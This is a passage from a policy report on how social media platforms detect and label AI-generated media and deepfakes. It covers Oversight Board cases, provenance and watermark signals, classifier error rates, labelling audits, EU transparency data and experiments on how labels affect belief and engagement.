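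On 8 December 2026 a majority of the Oversight Board agreed with Meta, according to the Board's *Meta Must Bring in New Measures To Better Identify AI Scam Content* (2026). A minority would have removed the post. They found the disclaimers unconvincing because viewers had to click through to other pages to see them, and because the monk said "we" and the post used the march's hashtag. The Patreon page also said any money left after costs "may" go to events like the march, which could encourage people to think they were supporting the monks.

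The majority's view is easier to defend if the only concern is fraud. Anyone who paid had to go through the Patreon page, which said the project was unofficial. Most of the 100,000 viewers presumably never went there, so they could have believed in the monk without losing any money. For them, the Board's remedy was that the post should have carried the AI info label. Meta had rejected a label because the post was not connected to a time-sensitive event such as an election or crisis. This reason makes little sense for scams, which can happen at any time.

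The Board also told Meta to stop treating urgency as a requirement for charity fraud. The requirement doesn't appear in the public rule, but Meta's reviewers still look for it. Scammers often rush their victims, so urgency is useful evidence, but requiring it exempts scammers who don't.

### Whether consent and fraud are easier to judge

For sexual images, consent is an easier test to apply than deception, partly because wrongly removing an image that somebody agreed to rarely harms public debate. The 48-hour deadline in the TAKE IT DOWN Act is therefore easier to justify than California's 72-hour deadline for election deepfakes, under which platforms would have had to decide what was true and what was parody.

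But an easier test helps only if someone applies it. Meta's software flagged the Instagram video, two users reported it and one appealed, but no human reviewed it until the Board took the case. Three users reported the monk video as a scam, and Meta's automated and human reviewers reached the same answer each time. More reviewers might have helped the woman on Instagram but would have made little difference to the monk video, because the disagreement was about what counts as fraud.

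Fraud is generally harder to judge than consent because it depends on the poster's intent and on payments that often take place on another site. A moderator can ask a celebrity whether an endorsement is real, but would learn little by asking the owner of the monk page whether it was honest.

Neither test covers the fake war footage of Haifa, which showed destruction that hadn't happened and contained no request to viewers. The slowed video of the mayor's speech doesn't fit either test well. She never agreed to the edit, but a rule that let her remove the video for that reason would also let her remove a cartoon of herself.

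## Finding the content the definition covers

Platforms can't apply their rules on consent and fraud, or their broader rules on manipulated media, until someone finds the post. To find posts, they rely on uploaders' declarations, data in the files, detection software, user complaints and copies of known fakes. Most of these signals show only how a file was made, but many rules depend on whether it deceives or harms people.

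### What uploaders and files reveal

Creator disclosure takes platforms the least effort to collect and is potentially the most accurate signal, because uploaders usually know whether they used AI. But people who want to deceive won't disclose it, and even honest creators have a reason to hesitate. *Drowning in AI Slop*, an audit by Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), cites studies in which people engaged less with posts that carried AI labels.

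A disclosure also tends to get lost when someone else copies the video. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, a study by the research organisation AI Forensics, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) traced a TikTok video of what looked like a nuclear explosion to a YouTube channel that specialised in synthetic explosions. The channel had disclosed the use of AI in the description and hashtags, and YouTube showed a notice. On TikTok, the clip had no disclosure and was presented as real footage from Iran.

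On 2 December 2026, Meta gave creators a stronger reason to disclose realistic AI content. Instagram will stop recommending such content if it lacks a label and may also restrict accounts that repeatedly post it unlabeled, according to Sunnetci (2026) in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content* that the same penalty applies on Facebook. The disclosure requirement now covers photorealistic images, which Meta previously exempted. Creators can regain their reach by adding the label or winning an appeal.

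This is much clearer than Meta's earlier threat of unspecified penalties. But Meta can penalise only the undisclosed content it detects, and it concedes that its software can't find every AI post. Instagram has also begun warning creators before they publish if a file contains signs of AI. The warning will help people who forgot to disclose, but it also shows dishonest uploaders which files they need to strip of those signs before posting. In *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, Harrison Dupré (2026) questioned whether Meta would enforce the rule effectively, given how many fake veterans and faith healers are already on its platforms.

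Provenance data depends less on the uploader's honesty, because the AI tool writes it. The cryptographic signature in Content Credentials lets a platform check who issued the record and whether anyone has changed it. A valid record is strong evidence of where a file came from, but a platform can't conclude anything from a missing one, because some tools never write a record and files often lose the data when people copy and share them.

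An invisible watermark is part of the picture or sound, so it may survive a screenshot, which would lose the metadata. The generator makes tiny changes that people can't notice but a matching detector can. Each watermark needs its own detector, although some companies now use the same watermark. Rijsbosch and colleagues found Google's SynthID watermark in images from OpenAI and Runway. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from 13 AI companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of those.

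A platform also has to use the signal. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) found that most of the AI content French parties uploaded during that year's municipal elections had no label, even when it contained a watermark such as SynthID.

### Why an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

A classifier is software trained on many real and generated examples. It scores each new file on how closely the file resembles the generated ones, and the platform decides how high a score must be before it acts. This works without the uploader's cooperation or a mark in the file. But the score is an estimate, and how much a platform should trust it depends on how common fakes are among the posts it checks.

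Suppose a classifier catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of real posts. These figures are generous, since the best system that Chrysidis and colleagues tested on images from X was right only 70% of the time. The table shows what would happen if a platform ran this hypothetical classifier on 10,000 posts.

| | 1% of posts are fake | 11% of posts are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes | 100 | 1,100 |
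| Fakes flagged | 95 | 1,045 |
| Real posts | 9,900 | 8,900 |
| Real posts flagged | 198 | 178 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 85% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns. When fakes are rare, even a small error rate on the many real posts produces more false alarms than correct flags. The 11% in the second column is the share of posts on risky topics, such as war, disasters and politicians, that Rijsbosch and colleagues found to be deepfakes. A platform would therefore get far more reliable results by running the classifier on posts about those topics than on everything people upload.

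It could also require a higher score before flagging a post. If that cut the false alarms to 0.2% of real posts but caught only 80% of fakes, about 80% of the flags would be right even where 1% of posts were fake. The classifier would miss 20 of the 100 fakes instead of five. The better setting depends on what happens to a flagged post. Under Meta's December rule, a photographer could lose their recommendations over a false alarm until an appeal succeeds.

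Meta's software had made obvious mistakes only three months earlier. Instagram users complained that it had put AI labels on photos they had edited with ordinary tools, such as the background remover in the design program Canva, but not on AI-generated pictures. gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) suggested that the software was reacting to metadata or traces of processing. Qué!'s *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (2026), a Spanish news report, described the same two failures.

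### Complaints and Community Notes

A user who reports a post may know something that software can't detect in the file. Someone who was at the swimming pool can say that the mayor was sober. But people also report posts because they dislike them, so a report establishes only that somebody objected. Reports are most useful for choosing what to check next. If fakes are more common among reported posts than among posts in general, a classifier or a human reviewer will be right more often when checking them. The platform still has to check the reported posts, and Meta didn't do so when six users reported the fake video from the war between Israel and Iran.

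Community Notes come closer to showing whether a post is deceptive, which is the test in deception rules, because a note can explain what is misleading about the post. On Meta's platforms, a note can be up to 500 characters long and must link to a source. Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, says that a contributor must rate ten notes before their ratings count.

Copies don't always need their own notes, although Mündges's account suggests they do. When Meta's systems find identical or nearly identical posts in the same app, Meta asks the raters whether the note fits those too, and adds it if enough of them agree. The forty copies of the mayor's clip could then share one note, but a copy on Instagram would not get a note written on Facebook.

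Publishing a note takes time because someone has to notice the post and write the note, and then enough people with different views have to rate it. Meta puts notes on recent and viral posts higher in the raters' queue, but it doesn't say in its explanation of the feature how long publication takes. Meta does notify some people who had already reposted the content or commented on it, which makes a late note more useful. A note can also disappear and reappear during its first two weeks as more ratings come in. Finding enough interested raters may be the hardest part for a clip about a small-town mayor posted a week before an election.

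Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* examined posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, and found that only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a Community Note, compared with 20.5% on X. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that it now adds notes to twice as many posts a day as its US fact-checking programme had labelled, and that its system is newer than X's.

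Both claims can be true, because volunteers may write many notes about things that fact-checkers would never have examined. The comparison covers false claims of every kind, not just manipulated media, and AFP's choices are only one guide to what needs correcting. But a platform that relies on notes can't count on them to reach the posts that professionals consider worth checking.

Few notes pass the rating process. A submission in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) quotes a Meta executive's figures from September 2025, when contributors had written more than 15,000 notes and Meta had published 6% of them, or about 900. The total has since grown much larger.

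### Copies of a known fake

Once a person has established that a recording is fake, software can search for copies by reducing the file to a short fingerprint and comparing it with those of other uploads. Matching is the only automated method that can apply a human judgement about deception to new posts. It fails if the copy differs too much, as with the pro-Duterte video that had an added song, or if a new caption changes what the post means.

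The Oversight Board's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* concerns Meta's refusal to label some copies of a fake. In October 2024, less than two weeks before the region's parliamentary elections, a media outlet with about four million Facebook followers posted a two-minute audio clip. The outlet was affiliated with the Kurdistan Democratic Party (KDP), one of the two main parties. The caption called the clip a "recorded conversation" between Bafel and Qubad Talabani, brothers in the rival Patriotic Union of Kurdistan (PUK), about their "sinister plans" to rig the vote. One of the voices said the PUK was guaranteed at least 30 seats but had to "get rid" of 11 seats that helped the KDP.

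The post was flagged three times, and Meta acted on none of the flags. A user reported it on the day it appeared, and Meta closed the report automatically. A system that looks for content likely to go viral also flagged it, but Meta closed that case because the post wasn't spreading fast enough for a review. Then a second user reported it, and Meta closed that report too and rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier's score. The post reached about 200,000 views.

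A day after that user turned to the Oversight Board, Meta's election team found three other posts with the same audio on the pages of the same outlet and of the KDP. Together they had more than 1.5 million views. Meta asked a news organisation and one of its Trusted Partners, outside groups that advise it, whether the audio was real. They noticed that the conversation was stilted and the background sound disjointed, and AI detection tools also rated the clip as suspicious. Meta put a High Risk label on the three posts but did not label the fourth.

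Meta said that labelling every copy might mislabel posts that debunked or condemned the audio. The Board found this argument neither compelling nor supported by evidence. Some commenters on the unlabelled post believed the recording, and a follower of the outlet could have seen the same audio with a warning in one place and without one in another. The Board overturned Meta's decision in June 2025.

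The Board has the better argument. The label said that the content "may have been digitally created or altered to seem real", which is just as true of the audio in a post that debunks it. A journalist might find the label irritating, but it wouldn't misrepresent their post. Meta's concern would make more sense if Meta were removing the copies, because it would then remove the debunking posts too.

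The case revealed other limits. Meta's labels were not available in Sorani Kurdish, although people could use Facebook in that language. The warning Meta shows people who try to reshare a High Risk post did not work for Facebook reels, the format of this post. The Board also asked why one of the world's leading AI companies needed a news organisation to tell it whether a recording was fake.

In August 2025, Meta reported in *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* that its staff now consider "banking" an item when they give it a High Risk label. Banking means storing the item so that software can label identical copies. Posts that clearly condemn or debunk the fake are exempt. This should help with simple reposts, but applying the exemption requires reading each caption, and staff who only have to "consider" banking an item can decide not to. Meta also said it offered its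 labels in more than 70 languages, but it made no specific promise about Kurdish.

### Testing platforms with known AI files

Nobody outside the companies knows how many AI posts their systems miss. Researchers can test the systems by making AI files, uploading them and counting how many get labeled.

Indicator ran the first large test of this kind in October 2025. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own AI tools, while TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool.

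For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026, a reporter uploaded more than 200 new items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Whether a platform labelled an item depended on how the reporter had made it and even on the device used to upload it. Some of the failures began with the generators, since Meta apparently wasn't adding Content Credentials to pictures from its own AI site. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* pointed out that, in the same test, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube had labelled everything made with OpenAI's models.

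Rijsbosch and colleagues repeated the exercise on 21 September 2026 with ten AI tools. They asked each tool for a "hyperrealistic" image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools made only one or the other, so they ended up with 17 files. They posted the files from an empty account and checked for labels 24 hours later. YouTube received only the eight videos, so there were 59 uploads. The platforms labelled 36 of them, or 61%.

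| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

Instagram's rise from last place to first probably reflects a real improvement, since it labelled most of the test videos as well as the images, and Meta had said in the Iraqi case that it couldn't yet label video automatically. But the two tests used different tools, and the second included only one or two files from each tool, so the percentages aren't closely comparable.

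Fifteen of the 17 files contained machine-readable signs of AI, so the platforms could have labelled nearly all of them by reading those signs. TikTok missed both of the OpenAI files, although they carried Content Credentials, a standard that TikTok says it checks. YouTube missed an OpenAI video with the same kind of data, six months after its perfect score on OpenAI material. YouTube did label a video from the generator Luma that had no machine-readable mark, presumably because the detection system it introduced in May recognised the video.

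These tests are easy compared with real moderation. The researchers didn't strip the metadata, take screenshots or choose tools that leave no trace.

### What people see in their feeds

To find out how often labels reach viewers, researchers have to collect other people's posts and judge which ones are AI-generated. In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues looked at the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Germany, Poland and Spain. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and only about half of those disclosed it. All but one of the TikTok labels came from the creators. On Instagram, they found just 13 AI posts, three of which had labels.

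Videos that mixed AI and ordinary footage were the least likely to have a label. On TikTok, 17% of them had one, compared with 53% of videos made entirely with AI. Viewers arguably need labels most on the mixed videos.

In a follow-up, AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025) examined 354 TikTok accounts that mass-produced AI content. In one month, the accounts published more than 43,000 posts, which received 4.5 billion views. Of the AI content, 55% had no label, and TikTok itself had labelled less than 1.38%. Accounts that post this much AI content should be among the easier ones to detect, so the low figure suggests that TikTok was making little effort to find AI content on its own.

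Political parties were no more open about it. University of Amsterdam's *New campaign tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026) describes a project that followed parties and candidates in 30 Dutch municipalities on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X before the March local elections.

The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues is the most careful of these studies, and the only one to focus on deepfakes. At the end of August 2026, they used new accounts to collect posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They searched for 15 words related to public risks, such as "war", "migrants" and "politician", and five related to AI, such as "deepfake". After removing duplicates and older posts, they had 10,722 posts.

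Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts. They called a post a deepfake if it realistically showed people, places, objects or events that exist or plausibly could, and would falsely appear authentic to a viewer with little digital experience who watched it once at normal speed. They counted deepfakes made with any technique, but thought generative AI had produced 72 of the 75 they found.

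Of the 400 posts from the risk searches, 43 were deepfakes, and only 14 of those (33%) carried one of the platform's AI labels. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%, and the figures for individual platforms are even less certain. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. They included fabricated war footage, many fake scenes of politicians, and fake segments hidden inside longer compilations.

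The audit could have missed deepfakes in two ways. The researchers counted a post as generated only when they saw clear signs of it, so they probably overlooked the best fakes. The platforms had put AI labels on five posts that the researchers had classed as genuine or unclear. The researchers also couldn't see anything that a platform had already removed, so the 33% is not the share of all deepfakes that the platforms dealt with.

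Platforms found more AI content when the uploader wasn't hiding it. Labelling rates were much higher for posts from the AI-related searches, whose creators had often mentioned AI in the caption. This would also help explain why the platforms labelled 61% of the test uploads, which had their marks intact, but only a third of the deepfakes on risky subjects. In the full collection, creators had added roughly 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, a much smaller share than TikTok's creators had added in 2025. YouTube's labels became much more common on videos uploaded from July 2026 onward, shortly after it began using its new detection system.

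Viewers don't always see a post's label. On Instagram, 40% of labels appeared only in the post's description, and on YouTube 18% did. Some creators left a watermark in the picture, but 14 of the 31 posts with a visible mark had only a small Gemini symbol in the corner, which means little to anyone who doesn't know Google's AI tools.

### When the experts disagree

Better detection would not settle which detected posts a rule covers. The researchers practised on other posts and discussed the first 50 together, then two of them independently judged each of the remaining 450. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. On the main questions, such as whether a post was generated and whether it was a deepfake, kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.69, which is conventionally considered moderate to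 substantial agreement.

The kappa scores for the separate parts of the definition fell as low as 0.49. That lowest score overstates the disagreement, because the two people gave the same answer 91% of the time, and kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every post gets the same answer. The kappa of 0.55 for realism is more worrying, because pairs agreed 78% of the time on whether a post realistically imitated a genuine recording. Meta, YouTube and TikTok all use some version of that test to decide what creators must disclose.

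These three specialists had a detailed codebook and could search the internet and inspect accounts to resolve their disagreements. A creator deciding whether to tick a box has none of that help, and a classifier trained on human judgements will learn from people who disagreed. The researchers also saw many posts that fell outside their definition but could still do harm, such as obviously stylised pictures of politicians.

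## Judging whether the rule works: enforcement figures and label experiments

Outside researchers can examine only a few hundred posts at a time, but platforms have records of everything they remove or label. The EU's Digital Services Act makes them publish some of this information. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes two ways they do this. Platforms file a statement of reasons in a public database for each moderation action that affects a user, and they publish periodic reports with totals.

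### What the EU database counts

Platforms can tag a statement with the content type "Synthetic Media". Sekwenz found 153,138,573 statements with this tag from 25 September 2023 to 28 April 2026. Facebook filed about 118.3 million of them, Instagram 31.4 million, X 2.7 million and Threads 0.7 million.

| What the platform did | Statements | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the content | 129.79 million | 84.8% |
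| Demoted it | 19.08 million | 12.5% |
| Labelled it | 1.42 million | 0.9% |
| Restricted its visibility in another way | 1.16 million | 0.8% |

The figures don't support the conclusion that platforms remove about 90 pieces of synthetic media for every one they label.

The tag describes the type of content, not why it was removed. Facebook can tag a statement "Synthetic Media" when it removes an AI-generated picture for advertising a fake investment, even though it would have removed a genuine photograph in the same advertisement. Since July 2024 Meta has removed manipulated media only when it breaks another of its standards, so most of the later removals on Facebook and Instagram must have been for other reasons. Sekwenz also warns that the database counts statements rather than separate pieces of content.

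Labels are probably missing from the database for a legal reason. According to *Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and empirical analysis of the database, platforms have to report restrictions on content that is illegal or breaks their terms. A travel video with an AI info label isn't illegal and doesn't break Meta's terms, so Meta arguably has nothing to report. Instagram's filings fit this explanation. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 9.31% of its statements from January 2025 to September 2026 had the synthetic media tag, and that Instagram had removed or demoted the content in 99.97% of those cases. Yet about a third of the Instagram posts they collected for their audit had an AI label.

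*A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) found that, in its filings, X reported moderating almost nothing but synthetic media and making 99% of its recent decisions manually. The study calls this implausible because deepfakes are difficult to identify by hand at scale. Earlier research had found that X's filings contradicted its own transparency reports. X may be putting many kinds of content under one heading, so its 2.7 million statements are not a reliable count of deepfakes.

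TikTok and YouTube don't seem to use the tag at all, though they may still act on synthetic media. A TikTok filing from May 2026, in the DSA Transparency Database's *Statement of reason details* (2026), gives "Misinformation" as the ground for removal and lists hoaxes and misleading AI-generated content among the things TikTok prohibits. Readers can't tell from the filing whether TikTok removed a deepfake or a written rumour.

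### Meta's label counts

Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) gives worldwide figures for the AI info label from 1 to 29 October 2024. They exclude advertisements, except for a few ordinary posts that users had paid to promote. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from Meta's rounded minimums.

| App | Labelled items | Label views | Label actions | Actions per view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
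| Facebook | Over 360 million | Over 380 billion | Over 26 million | 0.007% |
| Instagram | Over 330 million | Over 1 trillion | Over 60 million | 0.006% |
| Threads | Over 730,000 | Over 150 million | Over 480,000 | 0.3% |

A label action is an interaction with the label, such as tapping it to learn more. On Facebook, there was about one label action for every 15,000 views.

The same user can view hundreds of labels, so one tap per 15,000 label views does not mean that only one user in 15,000 tapped a label. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, nevertheless reports a researcher's statement that only around 0.006% of users engaged with Meta's labels. Someone who scrolled past 20 labelled Instagram posts a day would have had 580 label views in the 29 days. At Instagram's average rate, roughly three in a hundred such people would have tapped a label.

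The low rate doesn't prove that people ignore the labels either. Meta counts a view when the app displays the label, whether or not anyone notices it, and a person who reads "AI info" and understands it has no reason to tap. But the rate is a problem for any design that puts useful details behind a tap, as the EU's Code of Practice encourages. If a note that someone had slowed the mayor's speech appeared only after a tap, hardly anyone would see it.

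Meta's figures can't be reconciled with the EU database. Meta counted nearly 700 million labelled items in 29 days, while the database contains 1.42 million labelling statements from all platforms over 31 months. Meta's count is worldwide, which explains part of the gap. Most of it probably arises because Meta counted every item whose label appeared on someone's screen, most of them presumably harmless, while the database is for restrictions on content that breaks a rule. Someone who saw only the database would think platforms normally remove AI content, whereas Meta's page suggests that labelling is the normal response.

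Neither source reports how much synthetic media there was, so neither can show what share the platforms missed. The same problem affects Meta's statement in December 2024 that AI content had accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. That figure covers only what fact-checkers examined and recognised, so it doesn't measure what people saw. It is also out of date, since AI content made up a much larger share of European fact-checkers' work by early 2026.

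### What TikTok and YouTube publish

TikTok publishes a quarterly figure for removals under its policy on edited media and AI-generated content. That policy accounted for 1.8% of the videos TikTok removed in the last quarter of 2025, according to BOL News' *TikTok updates users on policy enforcement in Q4 2025 results*. TikTok removed 184,012,576 videos worldwide in the following quarter, according to Interspace Music's *TikTok Removes Over 884,000 Videos in Kenya in Q1 2026*. If the share stayed the same, TikTok removed about 3.3 million of them under that policy.

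IT-Online, a South African news site, gives a figure of 32,504 for that quarter. This presumably covers South Africa alone, though the article doesn't make that clear. The worldwide total is about a hundred times larger.

TikTok also reinstated 8,838,710 videos that quarter after further review. That is equivalent to about 5% of its removals and is the closest figure to an error rate in these reports. But it covers every policy, from nudity to spam, and leaves out wrongly removed videos that nobody reviewed again. In the EU, TikTok's systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, according to Global Dating Insights. That figure is a useful indication of TikTok's costs, but it doesn't measure whether the decisions were right.

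TikTok's total of more than 3 billion labelled videos has the same weakness as Meta's count. It can only rise, and it would rise faster if TikTok labelled more videos by mistake. YouTube doesn't appear to publish even a total for its AI labels.

Comparing the companies' periodic reports is difficult too. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) found that many platforms don't clearly explain how they compile their statistics, and that the reports vary in structure. The EU has since introduced official templates, which should make the totals easier to compare, but they still won't cover posts on which a platform made no decision.

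### Labels about process and labels about deception

Researchers can test whether labels leave viewers better informed by showing the same post to some people with a label and to others without one. Even a complete count of labels couldn't show this.

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared labels that describe how an image was made (process labels) with labels that warn it may mislead (harm labels). The difference resembles the one between technique-based and harm-based rules. In late 2023 they ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in total. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some saw one of several labels in a small banner under the image, and others saw no label. Participants then said how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated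 task, and rated how much they believed the post's claim.

In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary. "False" reduced it by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. If the answers follow a bell curve, "Manipulated" moved a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 39th percentile, and "AI-Generated" moved them to about the 44th. The difference between those two labels was statistically significant, but the difference between "AI-Generated" and "False" could have been due to chance.

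The second experiment also tested combined labels. The largest reduction, 0.34 standard deviations, came from telling people both that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead them. The plain "AI-Generated" label, which is the closest to what Meta and TikTok use, had no detectable effect in either experiment on people's stated willingness to share, like or comment. People found it more useful than the harm labels for understanding how the image was made, so it works if a platform only wants to tell them that.

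A German experiment found no advantage for harm labels over AI labels. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI images, and asked whether the events shown had happened. The "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations and the "Misleading" label by 0.28. However, the "Misleading" label also had smaller text stating that the post contained AI-generated media, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of a warning about deception.

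Other results are less encouraging. In *It Works When It Works*, labels on political images changed people's beliefs about whether a human had made the images, but not about whether the images were true. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that 1,601 Americans were about as persuaded by an AI-written policy message whether or not a label identified it as AI-generated. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label made an article seem less accurate to British readers but didn't change their support for the policy it discussed. The last two studies used text, and an argument can be good whoever wrote it. A fake video is presented as evidence that something happened, so an AI label ought to matter more.

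### Influence after a warning

Viewers may still be influenced by a video they know is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit to a bribe while being secretly filmed. Some first read a warning that this particular video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession. In the third experiment, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat.

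The table shows how many people judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning that deepfakes exist | Warning about this video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, fake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, fake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

The figures for the official are from the second experiment, in which 10.4% of the control group judged him guilty on the basis of the video. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the fake confession's effect. People who didn't believe the warning account for only some of the remaining effect. Among those who had seen a warning and said they thought the video was fake, 45% to 54% still relied on it to find the person guilty, depending on the experiment.

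The groups were small, with only 34 people in the one that saw the fake official and the specific warning. The fictional setting is a bigger problem. Participants knew only what the researchers told them about Carter, so some may have treated his confession as part of the story, a possibility Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they can't rule out. People who knew the official might rely on the video less, but many voters know almost nothing about their local politicians and might never see the mayor speak except in a doctored clip.

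*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reported two further experiments, which found that a warning doesn't work better when people also have reason to distrust the witness in the video. The warning again reduced judgements of guilt only partly, and in one experiment it had a larger effect when the witness seemed highly credible.

These warnings were more prominent than most platform labels because participants read them before the video started. Some participants in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues said they did not notice the banner at first, even though they were shown only one post. Platform labels may therefore have less effect than the table suggests. The table also shows that falsely labelling the official's real confession as a deepfake cut the share of participants who found him guilty based on the video from 89.7% to 65.8%, so a false label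 could help a guilty politician.

### What labels do to other posts

If people get used to seeing labels on fakes, they may assume that anything unlabelled is genuine. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. The Oversight Board had the same worry in 2024.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested it with 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. They showed them news posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on the AI images, and a third saw some labels that were wrong. The labels had three effects:

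- People were slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI images. They judged 84.9% of these posts correctly when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't.
- They were less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images.
- They were more likely to believe false claims accompanied by human-made images.

Overall, labels made people very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The difference was barely significant, so the safer conclusion is that the labels didn't help. People seem to have treated a label as a sign that a claim was false and no label as a sign that it was true. They kept relying on the labels even in the group where some were wrong.

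The third effect matters most for deciding which techniques a rule should cover. A false claim with a genuine photograph is usually miscaptioned media, the most common type in the Community Notes that Chrysidis and colleagues analysed. A platform that labels only AI content may make miscaptioned media a little more convincing.

Researchers agree less about unlabelled fakes. Pawelczyk and colleagues labelled three of the six AI images shown to each person in the treatment groups. Seeing labels raised belief in the unlabelled images, taken together, by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth the size of a label's direct effect. When they analysed the two kinds of unlabelled image separately, the increase was significant for genuine photographs but not for AI images. The result isn't necessarily bad, because believing genuine photographs more is an improvement.

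*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a study of 11,044 participants, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic, and that labels reduced belief in true posts. In *It Works When It Works*, labels made unlabelled AI images seem more authentic by comparison but also made people more suspicious of images in general, so the total effect on the unlabelled images was close to zero.

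The German figures allow a rough estimate of how many fakes a platform has to label before labelling does more good than harm. If a label lowers belief in a fake by 0.27 standard deviations, and belief in every unlabelled fake rises by the full 0.057, the two effects balance when the platform labels about 17% of fakes. At the 33% that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes on risky subjects, average belief in fakes would fall by only about 0.05 standard deviations. The estimate ignores how the effect on unlabelled posts changes as labels become more common, and it leaves out miscaptioned media. It suggests that labelling some AI fakes is better than labelling none, but that most of the benefit depends on labelling many more of them.

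The Debrief describes a study in which more than 400 people rated science posts. Telling them that AI had produced a post made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible. It would be unwise to rely on a single study with such a surprising result, but platforms can't assume that an AI label always makes people more sceptical of false information.

### The cost to creators

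Labels can also reduce engagement with posts that deceive nobody. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) used 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts to study what happened on TikTok after it introduced its disclosure rule, according to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* reports that likes fell by 7% to 8%. Creators chose which posts to disclose, so the TikTok data can't fully separate the effect of the label from differences between the posts, but the researchers also ran eight experiments that supported the finding. They concluded that people felt less connected to the creator, partly because they thought the creator had made less effort. A disclosure that showed how much work had gone into a post did less damage.

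A Danish study found that engagement with posts fell further when labels indicated more AI involvement. Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer showed almost 700 people posts labelled as human-made, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. For posts meant to create an emotional connection, such as a travel influencer's sunset, emotional engagement was about 24 percentage points lower with the "enhanced" label and 46 points lower with the "generated" label, Sørensen reports. For informative posts, the reductions were 13 and 27 points. The experiment measured reactions to labels, so these figures shouldn't be read as a forecast of lost likes. They do help explain why photographers objected so strongly when Instagram put "Made with AI" on pictures they had only retouched.

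Some studies find no loss of engagement. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, compared ten label designs and found that the design affected how far people trusted the label but not how much they engaged with the post. The plain AI label that Wittenberg and colleagues tested on misleading images didn't reduce stated engagement either. The findings may differ because people follow influencers for a personal connection, which AI weakens, but share shocking news images for other reasons. If so, AI labels penalise honest creators without doing much to slow the spread of fakes. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by putting the same label on both kinds of post.

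None of these experiments shows how people respond to labels after seeing them for months. Tech Policy Press' *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise* argues that people stop noticing warnings that appear constantly, including the important ones. This is plausible but needs measuring. Participants in the image experiments saw between one and a few dozen posts, whereas Instagram displayed its label more than a trillion times in a month.

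### What a platform would need to publish

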